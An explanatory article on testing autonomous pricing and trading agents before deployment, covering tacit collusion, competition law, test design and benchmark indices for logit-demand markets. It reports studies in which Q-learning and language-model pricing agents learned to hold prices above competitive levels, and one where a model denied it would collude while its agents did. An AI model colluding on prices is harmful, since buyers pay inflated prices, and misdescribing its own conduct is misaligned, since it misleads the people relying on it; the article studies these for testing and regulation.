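# Pre-deployment market tests for autonomous pricing and trading agents

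## Pricing agents and tacit collusion

A pricing agent is software that sets a firm's prices without a person approving each one. A trading agent places bids, offers or orders in auctions and financial markets on its owner's behalf. In a pre-deployment market test, testers run either kind of agent against other agents in a simulated market and judge the resulting market before a firm relies on the agent. The test's main purpose is to catch tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so or communicating with each other.

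Nobody has a good count of pricing agents. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note for competition authorities, gathers surveys from 2015 to 2021, mostly of firms with an online presence. A substantial minority of these firms used software to track rivals' prices, but only a small share of that minority let software change their own prices automatically. The surveys predate pricing by language models. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have since adopted generative AI pricing tools.

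### What the agent does each period

A pricing agent works in periods, which may last a week or a few minutes. At the start of each period, it takes in the information the firm can observe, including the product's cost, the firm's own past prices and sales, and usually rivals' posted prices. It then sets a price. Customers choose where to buy, and the agent records the firm's sales and profit. Agents differ mainly in how they use this information to choose a price.

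The simplest pricing agents follow a rule that a person wrote. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) describes tools that Amazon, Walmart and eBay offer sellers for tying a price to a particular competitor's. Anyone with access to such a rule can read it and see what it will do.

Learning software has no fixed rule. The best-known type in this field is Q-learning, which keeps a table of scores. Each row is a situation, such as "last week we both charged the high price", and each column is a price the agent could charge now. The score estimates the current and future profit from charging that price in that situation. Most of the time the agent charges the price with the best score, but it occasionally tries another at random because it has no other way to find out whether a better one exists. After each period, it uses the profit it earned to correct only the score for the price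 it charged in that situation, so learning is very slow. The agent starts with no information about markets, not even that a lower price tends to sell more, and learns only from feedback in its own market.

A language-model agent is already trained when a firm starts using it, on a vast body of text unrelated to the particular market. Each period, the firm's system sends the model a prompt containing a goal in plain language, the product's cost, a history of prices and sales, and the model's own notes from the previous period. The model returns a price and new notes. In the usual set-up the model itself doesn't change between periods, so its memory of the market is the text in the prompt. Its prior training lets it price sensibly from early on, without a long and costly run of random trials. But its behaviour may also depend partly on what its training text contained about competitors and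 price wars, or on the wording of the goal, and a firm that buys the tool can't easily tell which of these is affecting its prices.

### One week and many weeks

Suppose two online shops, Alder and Birch, sell the same kettle, and each week each shop picks a low or a high price. The profits below (in thousands of dollars, say) come from an example in Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019). Alder's profit is listed first in each pair.

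| | Birch prices low | Birch prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Alder prices low | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| Alder prices high | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

Suppose the shops compete for only one week. If Birch prices high, Alder earns 6 by pricing low and 4 by pricing high. If Birch prices low, Alder earns 2 by pricing low and 1 by pricing high. Alder therefore does better with the low price whatever Birch does. The same is true for Birch, so both price low and earn 2. The low price is the Nash price, the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a one-period market. Economists usually take it as the competitive benchmark. Most firms can charge somewhat more than cost even when they compete, so the Nash price need not equal cost. The high price is the monopoly price because joint profit is largest when both shops charge it, at 8, compared with 7 when only one does and 4 when neither does. Any price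 above the Nash price is supracompetitive.

Now suppose the shops compete every week with no known end date, and Birch follows a simple rule: charge the high price as long as both shops have always done so, and the low price forever after any cut. Alder can still undercut Birch this week and earn 6 instead of 4. But Birch will then price low from next week on, and the most Alder can earn is 2 a week instead of 4. Alder therefore gains 2 this week but loses 2 in every later week. After ten weeks it has earned 24, compared with 40 if it had kept its price high.

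Whether that deters Alder depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives next period's profit relative to this period's. The gain from cutting is 2, and the loss, counted from today, is 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). The loss is at least as large as the gain if δ is one half or more. A shorter price war deters Alder only at a higher δ. With these profits, a one-week war can't deter any shop that discounts future profit at all, because it costs the shop 2δ, which is less than 2. A two-week war works if δ is above roughly 0.62.

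The threat must also be believable, and it is, because once Alder is pricing low, Birch earns more by pricing low too (2 against 1). And the shops must not know which week will be their last. If they did, both would cut prices that week, since no punishment could follow. They would then have no later high prices to lose by cutting the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

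People find this kind of tacit collusion hard to start. A manager may mistake a rival's clearance sale for an attack and start a needless price war, or notice a real price cut only after many customers have switched. Software reduces both problems. Sethi points to agents that can respond to a rival's cut within an hour, which leaves the rival hardly any time to profit from it.

### Can software find its way there?

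The shops' reasoning above is the sort of thing a manager could work out on paper. Q-learning contains nothing like it, and yet its scores can lead to the same place. The correction after each period is

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation),

where α is a small number that sets how far one experience moves the score. Say α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. Alder's agent has a score of 40 for "both priced high last week, price low now", and it tries the cut. It earns 6, a good week. But the cut puts it into a situation where Birch retaliates, and the best score there is only 30. The new score is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (6 + 27), or 39.3. The score for undercutting has gone down after the most profitable week the shop could have, because the weeks that follow are worth less.

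That only works if the rival already retaliates, and at first both agents price more or less at random. Each is learning against an opponent that keeps changing. Harrington notes that theory doesn't determine where such a pair ends up. They might arrive at competitive prices or at a scheme that holds prices high, and researchers had to run experiments to find out.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested Q-learning agents in a simulated market. The agents had no instruction to collude and no contact except through prices, yet they consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. When the experimenters forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and after a short price war both gradually returned to about their earlier prices. Prices were close to competitive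 when the agents had no memory or gave no weight to the future, conditions under which punishing a price cut could not work.

The result started a field, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that their agents learned slowly. Even at a few minutes per period, a real firm would wait years for prices to settle, although they began to climb well before then. Fish and colleagues considerably weakened this objection by putting language models into nearly the same market. The models were told in lay terms to maximise long-run profit, with no instruction to collude, and they quickly reached supracompetitive prices. Their written notes also included the aim of avoiding price wars, and inserting such notes into an agent's prompt made it charge more.

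### Collusion and merely high prices

A high price alone is weak evidence of collusion. Harrington defines collusion by the firms' strategies, which produce high prices by rewarding rivals for keeping prices up and punishing them for cutting. A government price floor can hold prices above the competitive level without collusion. A rise in wholesale costs raises every shop's price at once because it raises the competitive price itself.

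Software can also produce high prices by accident. Sethi retells the case of two Amazon sellers offering the same biology textbook. One, which had better reviews, set its price each day at 1.27059 times the other's. The other set its price at 0.99830 times the first one's. Although the second seller kept undercutting the first, each round of the two rules raised the price by about 27 per cent, and it passed $23 million.

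In an early experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learning agents chose how much to produce. They held back output, which raises prices, and the two researchers called this collusion. Calvano and colleagues doubt it, because the agents held back even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, and such agents cannot punish a rival for producing more. In their view, the agents had more likely failed to learn their best strategy, and the distinction matters for policy because a firm would soon drop software that was losing it money. That is a fair point, but it assumes that the firm notices the loss, and buyers pay the high price in the meantime whatever its cause.

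Firms collude explicitly when they agree to fix prices, and tacitly when they coordinate prices without an agreement. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in 2015 to explicit collusion. He and other sellers had agreed to fix prices and used a pricing algorithm to carry out the agreement. Petrol stations are the standard example of tacit collusion. In a case about Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, plaintiffs accused four of its nine stations of fixing prices that averaged 56 cents a gallon above those on nearby Cape Cod. The court had no evidence of an express agreement and attributed the similar prices to how easily each station could watch and respond to the others.

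### What the law forbids

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, which courts now read as requiring an agreement. Harrington quotes Judge Richard Posner as saying that the section only forbids firms from "agreeing or conspiring not to compete". In practice, plaintiffs nearly always need evidence that the firms communicated in some way. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty is slightly broader, covering "concerted practices" as well as agreements, including indirect contact meant to influence a rival. But it leaves firms free to "adapt intelligently" to what competitors do or seem about to do, a phrase from the case law that appears in *Algorithmic Collusion*, an article in European Papers.

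Judges know that tacit collusion hurts buyers, but they usually let it go unpunished for two reasons. First, parallel prices are ambiguous evidence. When one petrol station raises its price and the next one follows, both may be passing on a rise in the cost of crude oil, or the second may have accepted the first's invitation to raise prices. Second, there is no good remedy. A court can order firms to stop meeting, but it can hardly order a shop to set prices without considering how its rival will react.

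The same gap exists for software that learns to collude by itself. The OECD found in 2023 that existing law covers algorithms that carry out a human agreement but may not cover autonomous tacit collusion, of which it knew no cases. Brambilla (2025) discusses this gap in Article 101 in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*. Even rivals who share one supplier's pricing software can be hard to hold liable. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, about Las Vegas hotels, a US appeals court ruled against the customers in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case. Sethi reads the ruling as treating a shared pricing service as lawful parallel conduct. That reading may be too broad, because the customers had dropped their claim of a conspiracy through the software before the appeals court ruled.

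Sethi is also in a minority that thinks the law already covers algorithmic tacit collusion, because courts can examine and test software in a way they never could a manager's mind. Whether or not courts accept the legal argument, its practical premise is right, since a tester can run an agent a thousand times and change one thing at a time.

A tester has to do something like this because ordinary inspection reveals so little. If pricing agents run Alder and Birch, the records for any single week look innocent. Alder usually charged the same as the week before, as a careful shopkeeper might. In the one week when Birch cut its price, Alder matched it, as competitors normally do. The shops exchanged no messages, and both owners asked only for profit. Once the agents have settled, there may be no more price wars to find, because the threat of one is enough to keep both prices up. Buyers are paying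 the monopoly price every week, even though each price in the records has a reasonable explanation.

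## What a pre-deployment market test is

Four conditions set a market test apart from other ways of checking an agent. The agent acts over many periods, and other agents in the market respond to what it does. The testers judge the agent by the market's outcome, such as the average price, or by how it behaves across periods. The test takes place before any customer pays a price the agent has set.

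The kettle example shows why each condition is needed. A one-week test can't reveal tacit collusion because neither Alder nor Birch can punish the other within a single week. If Birch's prices don't depend on Alder's, Alder can't start a price war by cutting its price, so testers can't find out whether it would keep its price high to avoid one. Testers who judged each price on its own would clear both shops. The test has to come before launch to protect buyers, who would already have paid the higher prices if testers found the collusion later.

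A responding agent can be a rival that follows a fixed rule and never learns, as long as the candidate's price this week can change the rival's price next week.

### The parts of a test

Testers have to settle several things before they start. The main language-model experiment by Fish and colleagues illustrates nearly all of them.

| Part | What testers decide | Choice made by Fish and colleagues |
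|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which prices count as competitive or collusive | The Nash and monopoly prices for the simulated demand and costs |
| Candidate agent | The model, with its instructions, memory and settings | GPT-4, with an instruction to maximise long-run profit and its own notes from the previous period |
| Opponent pool | Which agents the candidate meets | One rival with the same model and instructions |
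| Market | Demand, costs and what each agent can see | Two firms with equal costs; each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods |
| Shocks | How demand or costs change during a run | None |
| Horizon and runs | How many periods, and how many repetitions | 300 periods a run, and 21 runs for each of two versions of the instructions |
| Pass criterion | Which result fails the agent | None; they compared average prices over the last 50 periods with the benchmark |

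The last row distinguishes a test from an experiment. Fish and colleagues studied how language models set prices, so they did not need to define how high a price was too high. A tester must set that threshold, and should do so before the first run, because it is easy to choose a lenient one after seeing the results. The other rows limit what a pass means. An agent that keeps prices low against one copy of itself for 300 periods may behave differently against three different rivals, or when demand suddenly falls.

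### Reading the agent and running it

Harrington distinguishes two ways of examining a pricing agent. In static testing, an examiner reads the agent's program without running it. In dynamic testing, the examiner runs the program on chosen inputs and records the prices it sets.

Static testing can work on a Q-learning agent because its pricing rule is to pick the best-scoring price in each row of its table. Suppose Alder's agent has two prices to choose from and remembers one week. Its table has eight scores in four rows, one row for each combination of the two shops' prices last week. If the high price scores best after a week in which both shops priced high, and the low price scores best after every other week, the examiner has found a threat to punish price cuts without having seen a price war. But the table soon becomes unmanageable. With 15 possible prices it has 225 rows, and with a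 two-week memory as well it has 50,625.

For neural networks, the technology behind language models, Harrington expects reading the code to reveal little, because how the code produces a price is too complicated to follow. A language-model agent's prompt is at least in plain English. But Fish and colleagues tried two versions of their prompt, neither of which mentioned collusion, and one led to markedly higher prices. Someone who approved one version would probably have approved the other.

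An examiner can use dynamic testing without understanding the program. For example, the examiner could show Alder's agent two price histories that differ only in that Birch cuts its price at the end of one. If the agent charges less after the history with the cut, it responds to price cuts. Harrington sees two difficulties. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, and a learning agent may have changed since it set the prices that raised suspicion. He thinks the first is manageable if the examiner varies only the rivals' prices, over a representative sample of costs and demand.

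A market test is dynamic testing in which the agents produce one another's inputs. The tester doesn't have to guess which price histories matter, because the candidate and its rivals create them as they interact. However, the test doesn't cover any history that the agents don't create, so it works well in combination with inputs chosen by the tester. For example, a tester can let a simulated market settle and then force a price cut that the agents would never have made.

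### Asking the model

Asking an agent whether it will collude is much easier than running a market test, but its answer may not match how it sets prices. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who doesn't want to break the law and asks a language model whether it will lead them to collude with other sellers or form a cartel. They put this question to GPT-4 through ChatGPT in October 2024. The model answered that it wouldn't, described such arrangements as illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions, and offered to help the user set fair and competitive prices independently. In their main experiment, however, agents that used GPT-4 reached prices well above the Nash price.

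The answer wasn't exactly false. The merchant asked about cartels and collusion with other sellers, which most people would take to mean some kind of agreement, and the agents in the experiment never made one. Fish and colleagues treat the mismatch as a case of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. That may be part of it, but the mismatch could arise without it. The model was answering a single question with no rival present, while the high prices came from two agents reacting to each other over hundreds of periods.

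A more careful question ("will you cut your price if my competitor cuts theirs?") probably wouldn't solve the problem. Fish and colleagues decided against asking their agents to report their own strategies, citing evidence that language models are unreliable at describing how they would act in different circumstances.

### Recorded prices and live trials

Many firms would try a new agent on past data. Suppose Alder's owner has ten weeks of Birch's prices, all of them high, and runs the agent against this recording. Pricing high every week earns 40 in total. Undercutting every week earns 60, because the recorded prices stay high whatever the agent does. An agent trained this way will learn to undercut and will look competitive. But if the real Birch retaliates after the first cut, ten weeks of low prices earn only 24, and the agent soon has a reason to keep its price high that was absent from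 the recording.

A simulation against recorded prices isn't a market test, however many periods it covers, because recorded prices can't react to the agent. A silent trial, in which the agent suggests prices while a manager sets the real ones, isn't a market test either, because the rivals are reacting to the manager. A tester can still use recorded prices, either by inserting a price cut to see whether the agent follows it or by building simulated rivals that react as the real ones did.

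Suppose a chain of shops lets the agent set real prices in one town for three months. Real competitors respond, and the chain can judge the resulting prices, but customers are already paying those prices, so this is a live trial. The chain gets only one run and can't go back to see what would have happened if a competitor had cut its price in the second week. At one price a day, a run of 300 periods would take ten months, and the 42 runs in Fish and colleagues' main experiment would take about 35 years. The chain also doesn't know the competitive price in that town, whereas a tester who built the market can calculate it. A live trial does include real customers and competitors, which is a good reason to hold one after the agent has passed a market test.

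A trial of this kind is called a regulatory sandbox when a regulator supervises it. *The Methodology of Regulatory Sandboxes in the EU* (Poncibò and Zoboli, 2022) defines a sandbox as small-scale live testing of an innovation in a controlled environment, under an authority's supervision and with some special exemption or allowance. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank, credits the UK's Financial Conduct Authority with giving the model its identity in 2016. CIPL (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act now requires every member state to have a sandbox for AI systems. Firms may be slow to use them. Ahern (2025) points out that joining is voluntary, that the authorities can't relax legal rules for participants, and that taking part doesn't earn a firm a presumption that its system complies with the Act.

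### Screening prices after launch

Competition authorities can also look for collusion in the prices firms have charged. Harrington (2024) developed a screen for markets where several firms buy pricing software from the same supplier. The average price among adopters should rise with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the software, but shouldn't depend on that number if each firm decided independently. Other researchers have proposed regret audits, which use a firm's sales data to estimate how much more it could have earned by pricing differently.

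These methods study real markets, but they can begin only after buyers may have been overcharged. They also depend on what happened to occur, and a settled market may have had no price war. Even if there was one, lower costs or weaker demand could have caused it, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Science*. In a simulation, testers can hold costs and demand fixed and start the price war themselves.

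### Where the idea came from

Lawyers and economists have proposed parts of the market test since about 2016, mostly for purposes other than approving an agent before launch. The competition-law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke made two of the early proposals in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2017 note for the OECD (not the European Papers article of the same name).

One was an audit, in which a competition agency would run a firm's algorithm in a "sand box", a closed test environment with no real customers, and observe its effects. They compared the audit to merger review, in which an agency predicts whether a merger will harm competition. The comparison suggests that an agency could object to an algorithm as it can to a merger.

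Ezrachi and Stucke were themselves doubtful about auditing. The agency would have many algorithms to examine and few people qualified to examine them, and trade secrets would hinder its work. It would also need to know what prices would have been without the algorithm. Ezrachi and Stucke feared that neural networks might be impossible to audit, although this is a bigger problem for an examiner who tries to trace a network's reasoning than for one who only watches its prices. Their most lasting objection is that the algorithm in use may no longer be the one the firm submitted. This also applies to language-model agents whose model stays fixed, because their notes change every period. Ezrachi and Stucke suggested putting more of the burden on firms, through an industry code of practice and perhaps random inspections.

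Their other proposal, the "collusion incubator", would let the agency study tacit collusion in a simulated market, without passing or failing any firm's agent. The agency would build algorithms that shadow those in a real industry until they respond in the same way. It would then change the simulated market to see what makes collusion more or less stable. For instance, it could add a new entrant that cares less about future profit, or limit how often prices may change. Austria and Western Australia already have such limits for fuel. If a countermeasure failed in the incubator, the agency would have a reason not to impose it on a real market.

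Ezrachi and Stucke give an example of how a rule meant to help buyers could make collusion easier. Suppose the law lets firms cut prices at once but makes them wait before raising them. A dominant firm could punish a discounter by undercutting it, and the discounter, unable to raise its price right away, might have to cut further. Foreseeing this, the discounter might never offer the discount.

Harrington took up the incubator idea for another purpose, to decide which pricing algorithms the law should ban. His research programme has three steps:

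1. Run learning algorithms in many simulated markets, and note which runs end in competitive prices and which in supracompetitive ones.
2. Look for properties of the pricing rules that are present in the supracompetitive runs and absent from the competitive ones.
3. Run the markets again with those properties forbidden, and check that high prices become rarer without distorting competitive ones.

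Harrington judges a proposed ban by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the ban covers a collusive algorithm divided by the probability that it covers a competitive one. If a ban covers 80 of every 100 collusive algorithms and 10 of every 100 competitive ones, the ratio is 8. But if only one algorithm in ten is collusive, then out of 1,000 algorithms the ban covers 80 collusive ones and 90 competitive ones. Harrington also notes that regulators shouldn't simply make the ratio as high as possible, because a very narrow ban could miss most of the collusion.

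Harrington is fairly hopeful that a good ban exists. Firms gain from pricing software because it estimates demand better, adjusts quickly to market conditions and tailors prices to customers, and none of this requires punishing a rival. But a ban is difficult to design because competitors also respond to one another's prices. In a market with only two prices, he would forbid an algorithm to consider a rival's past prices, but he says he isn't recommending this for real markets.

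An algorithm that failed Harrington's test would expose its owner to legal liability. He suggests using Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. The test would serve mainly as evidence. A firm wouldn't have to pass it before launching an algorithm, but could have its software periodically check itself for forbidden properties.

Harrington also co-wrote the *Science* article, which kept the three steps. Calvano and colleagues explain that the work has to begin in a laboratory because courts rarely know enough about costs and demand to say what the competitive price would be. An experimenter does, and can therefore be sure which runs to study. Once researchers know what collusive rules look like, authorities could test firms' own algorithms for them. The article suggests that lawmakers or courts could make certain algorithms unlawful, as a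 2017 US case against the trader Michael Coscia did for certain programmed trading rules. Lawmakers or courts could instead hold firms responsible for whatever pricing rules their software learns, which would give firms a reason to monitor it.

The sandbox proposals came from a separate line of work on regulation. Poncibò and Zoboli (2023), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, see sandboxes as a form of anticipatory competition policy, in which authorities help to shape a market while it is still forming. They don't discuss pricing algorithms. Their closest example is a sandbox that the Greek competition authority created for business practices that promote sustainability. A firm submits a proposal, which may involve an agreement with competitors, and the authority can decide not to apply competition law to it during a supervised trial. Poncibò and Zoboli wonder whether this revives an older system,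 in which firms notified authorities of their agreements, and whether the authority has the money and staff for it. Proposals for an authority to examine pricing agents one by one raise the same question about money and staff.

*Pricing Algorithms and Antitrust Enforcement* (Van Cleynenbreugel, 2024) applies the sandbox to pricing algorithms. A firm would use its algorithm on real customers for a limited time, probably in a limited area, while a competition authority watched. The firm could then continue, modify or abandon the practice. Van Cleynenbreugel expects firms and the authority to learn from the trial, and firms to be less afraid of adopting useful software.

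Van Cleynenbreugel raises four practical issues. The first is that the algorithm needs enough data to show what it can learn, and the firm must be entitled to use that data. The second is which firms may take part. He would admit any firm already using a pricing algorithm that no authority has assessed, provided the firm has taken steps to comply with competition law. This would bring in early adopters, but some of the algorithms would already have been setting prices for years.

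The third is the method and scope of the test. The authority must decide in advance how to measure anticompetitive behaviour, which requires a team of technical experts, economists and lawyers. It must also choose how long the trial lasts and how large an area it covers. If the trial ends too early, the algorithm may not have finished learning. Authorities in different places would have to coordinate to avoid reaching opposite verdicts on the same conduct.

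The last issue is liability. Van Cleynenbreugel suggests sparing participants from fines or restricting private lawsuits during the trial, with some protection afterwards for firms that do their best to comply. It's unclear how much this would help firms, because they have little need of immunity if competition law doesn't cover tacit collusion by autonomous agents, though a firm that is unsure of the law may still want the reassurance. Customers in the trial area get no such protection, and if the algorithm learns to collude, they pay higher prices until someone stops it.

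## The competitive benchmark and the collusion index

To calculate the competitive price, a tester has to specify the firms' costs and how customers choose where to buy. Most experiments with pricing agents use the same market model. Calvano and colleagues took it from empirical studies of competition, Fish and colleagues reused it for language models, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark environment for research on algorithmic collusion.

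### The standard market

In each period all firms set their prices at the same moment, so no firm sees its rivals' new prices before choosing its own. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A formula known as logit demand then divides the customers among the firms:

qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + … + exp((aₙ − pₙ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here qᵢ is the share of customers who buy from firm i, pᵢ is the firm's price, aᵢ is the quality of its product and n is the number of firms. The outside option, buying from none of them, has value a₀. The function exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The parameter μ measures differentiation, or how much customers care about differences between the products other than quality and price.

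The formula gives each product a weight, and a firm's share is its weight divided by the total. Suppose Alder, Birch and two other shops each sell a kettle of quality 2, the outside option is worth 0 and μ is 0.25. If all four charge 2.00, each shop's weight is exp(0), or 1, and so is the outside option's. Each shop gets a fifth of the customers, and the remaining fifth buy nothing. A shop that charges 0.10 less than a rival sells about 1.5 times as much as that rival. If μ were 0.05, it would sell about 7.4 times as much.

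A firm's profit is its margin multiplied by its sales:

πᵢ = (pᵢ − cᵢ) × qᵢ

where cᵢ is the cost of one unit, here 1 for every shop. Rent and other fixed costs don't affect the best price, so the formula omits them.

These are the values that Calvano and colleagues chose for two firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses the same values but with four firms, so that four different language models can compete in one market. The agents never see the demand formula. Fish and colleagues also multiplied sales by 100, because "80.4 units sold" seemed more natural for a language model to read than 0.804, and multiplied all amounts of money by 1, 3.2 or 10 in case the models reacted to the size of the numbers. This rescaling doesn't change the economics, provided the tester rescales the benchmark too.

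### Finding the Nash price

If Alder raises its price slightly, it earns more on each kettle it still sells but loses some customers. With logit demand, the gain and the loss balance when

p = c + μ/(1 − q)

where q is Alder's own share. The share depends on the price, so a computer has to search for the price that satisfies the equation. That price is Alder's best response to what the other three charge.

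To find the Nash price, the tester starts all four shops at any price, replaces each price with the best response to the others, and repeats. Starting from 2.00, the prices go to 1.582, 1.408, 1.351, 1.336, 1.333 and 1.332, and settle at 1.331. Starting from cost, they rise to 1.277 and 1.319, and settle at 1.331 again. At that price no shop gains by changing its price, so even competing shops charge about a third more than cost. Each shop sells to 24.6 per cent of customers and earns about 0.0815, and fewer than 2 per cent buy nothing.

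In an unfamiliar market, repeated best responses might cycle or settle at different prices depending on where they start. *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (Morrow and Skerlos, 2010) proves that Nash prices exist under logit demand, even for firms with many products. *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing* (2026) gives conditions under which repeated best responses reach a single Nash price from any starting point. A tester who changes the demand formula can at least try several starting prices and check that they lead to the same final prices.

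### The monopoly price and the temptation to cut

Now suppose one owner controls all four shops and raises their prices together. A customer who leaves Alder can't find a cheaper kettle at Birch, so the owner loses only those who stop buying kettles altogether. The four shops' combined share replaces Alder's share in the equation:

p = c + μ/(1 − 4q)

The solution is 2.054, the monopoly price. At that price, each shop sells to 19.1 per cent of customers and earns 0.2011, about two and a half times the Nash profit. Almost a quarter of customers now buy nothing.

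If the shops have separate owners, each has a strong reason to undercut the others. Suppose Alder cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.054. Alder's weight is exp(2), or 7.39. The other three have weights of about 0.80 each, and the outside option has a weight of 1. Alder's share is 7.39 ÷ 10.80, or 68 per cent, and its profit rises from 0.20 to about 0.34. Each rival's profit falls to about 0.08, slightly less than it would earn if everyone competed. A smaller cut, to about 1.61, would earn Alder even more, 0.355.

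If any price cut returns the market to the Nash price for good, Alder loses about 0.12 in every later period. This threat deters even the most profitable cut if Alder's discount factor is at least 0.56. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.4 for two firms and point out that monopoly profit makes sense as a reference point only if firms are patient enough to sustain it.

Both benchmarks depend on the number of firms in the market. With two firms, the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) calculates 1.37 and 2.00 for three firms. More rivals push the competitive price down, while a cartel with more products can charge more because more customers find something they like.

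A new seller outside the cartel can lower both the Nash price and the monopoly price. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) added a third seller to a two-firm market and had it pick prices at random from a narrow range around the old Nash price. For the original two firms, the Nash price fell to 1.389 and the monopoly price to 1.563. A price of 1.45 is about a third of the way from the new Nash price to the new monopoly price, though it would look competitive by the old benchmark. Changes in demand or costs during a run can also shift the benchmark.

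### Three indices

Raw prices and profits are hard to compare across markets, so testers convert them to a common scale.

- Collusion index = (average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit)
- Price index = (average price − Nash price) ÷ (monopoly price − Nash price)
- Consumer-surplus index = (consumer surplus − surplus at the monopoly price) ÷ (surplus at the Nash price − surplus at the monopoly price)

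The first two are 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, and the third is the reverse. Consumer surplus is the value that customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. With logit demand, it equals μ times the natural logarithm of the total weight (the expression in square brackets in the demand formula), plus a constant that cancels out of the index. In the four-shop market, it is 1.02 at the Nash price and 0.36 at the monopoly price.

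Papers use different names for these measures. Calvano and colleagues call the profit measure the "average profit gain", and Garra calls the price measure the "collusion index", so it helps to check the formula before comparing results.

| Prices in the four-shop market | Customers who buy nothing | Average profit per shop | Collusion index | Price index | Consumer-surplus index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
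| All at 1.14 | 1% | 0.035 | −0.39 | −0.26 | 1.29 |
| All at 1.331 (Nash) | 2% | 0.0815 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alder at 1.50, others at 2.054 | 9% | 0.144 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| All at 2.054 (monopoly) | 24% | 0.201 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All at 2.71 | 81% | 0.081 | 0.00 | 1.91 | −0.47 |
| All at 3.00 | 93% | 0.034 | −0.40 | 2.31 | −0.52 |

When Alder cuts its price alone, the price index stays at 0.81 because three of the four shops still list the monopoly price. But most customers buy from Alder, so customers pay only about 1.64 on average. A tester can correct for this by weighting each shop's price by its sales.

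Small index values can also come from rounding. Calvano and colleagues let their agents choose among 15 prices, none of which was the Nash price. Two fully competitive agents would score about 0.12 if they settled on the nearest available price above the Nash price and about −0.02 if they settled on the nearest one below.

### Prices above the monopoly level

If all four shops charge 3.00, each product's weight is exp(−4), or 0.018, and each shop sells to 1.7 per cent of customers. Its profit is 2 × 0.017, or 0.034. The collusion index is (0.034 − 0.0815) ÷ (0.2011 − 0.0815), which is about −0.40. A tester who looked only at profit would call this market highly competitive, although the price is three times cost and 93 per cent of customers buy no kettle.

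The index fails here because profit falls on both sides of the monopoly price, so two prices can give the same index. An index of about −0.40 can mean that shops charge 1.14 or 3.00, and an index of 0 can mean that they charge the Nash price or 2.71. Lee and Park describe a negative index as destructive competition below Nash levels, which is right only for the lower price.

Calvano and colleagues' agents could hardly run into this problem. Their highest allowed price exceeded the monopoly price by only a tenth of the gap between the two benchmarks, and the collusion index at that price is still about 0.99. Language-model agents can usually choose from a much wider range of prices. Lee's, for example, could charge anything from 0 to 5.

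*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) calls pricing above the monopoly level irrational because demand falls too far. That is true of a firm that knows its demand, but the agents have to discover theirs. Some of Fish and colleagues' agents priced above the monopoly level, and in four of Lee's runs all four firms opened at 3.00 and stayed there. In their notes, the agents described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave, but a single firm that cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned 0.54, sixteen times what it earned at 3.00.

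Reporting the price index alongside the collusion index solves most of the problem. At a price of 3.00, the price index is (3.00 − 1.331) ÷ (2.054 − 1.331), or about 2.3, which is too high to be mistaken for competition. The consumer-surplus index measures the harm more directly and shows that customers are worse off than under a cartel. It's also important to calculate the indices for each run before averaging. If half the runs end at 1.14 and half at 3.00, the average price is 2.07, which looks like a steady monopoly even though no run ended near the monopoly price.

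In the name "collusion index", "collusion" loosely means any supracompetitive outcome, as it does in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024). None of the three indices shows how the prices came about.

### Is the Nash price the right benchmark?

The benchmark is only as accurate as the cost and demand figures used to calculate it, and in a real market both are uncertain. Four shops with a cost of 1 that collude at 2.054 charge the same price as four competing shops with a cost of about 1.75. Someone who saw only prices and sales couldn't tell which group was colluding. *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) addresses this problem for economists who work with market data. They need a variable that shifts firms' margins but is unrelated to the costs they can't see.

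Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same weakness in an audit based on a seller's data. Q-learning sellers that had reached supracompetitive prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones. Hartline and colleagues suggest that the authority investigate which costs are reasonable in that industry and rule out the rest.

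The same difficulty arises when a tester wants the simulation to resemble a particular real market. Competition economists already build such models to predict the effects of mergers. R Documentation's *(Nested) Logit Demand Calibration and Merger Simulation* describes software that calculates logit demand from firms' prices, market shares and margins. But the software assumes that the firms already charge Nash prices. If the four shops were colluding at 2.054, this method would put μ at about 0.85 instead of 0.25. The tester would then attribute the high margins to loyal customers and take 2.054 as the competitive price.

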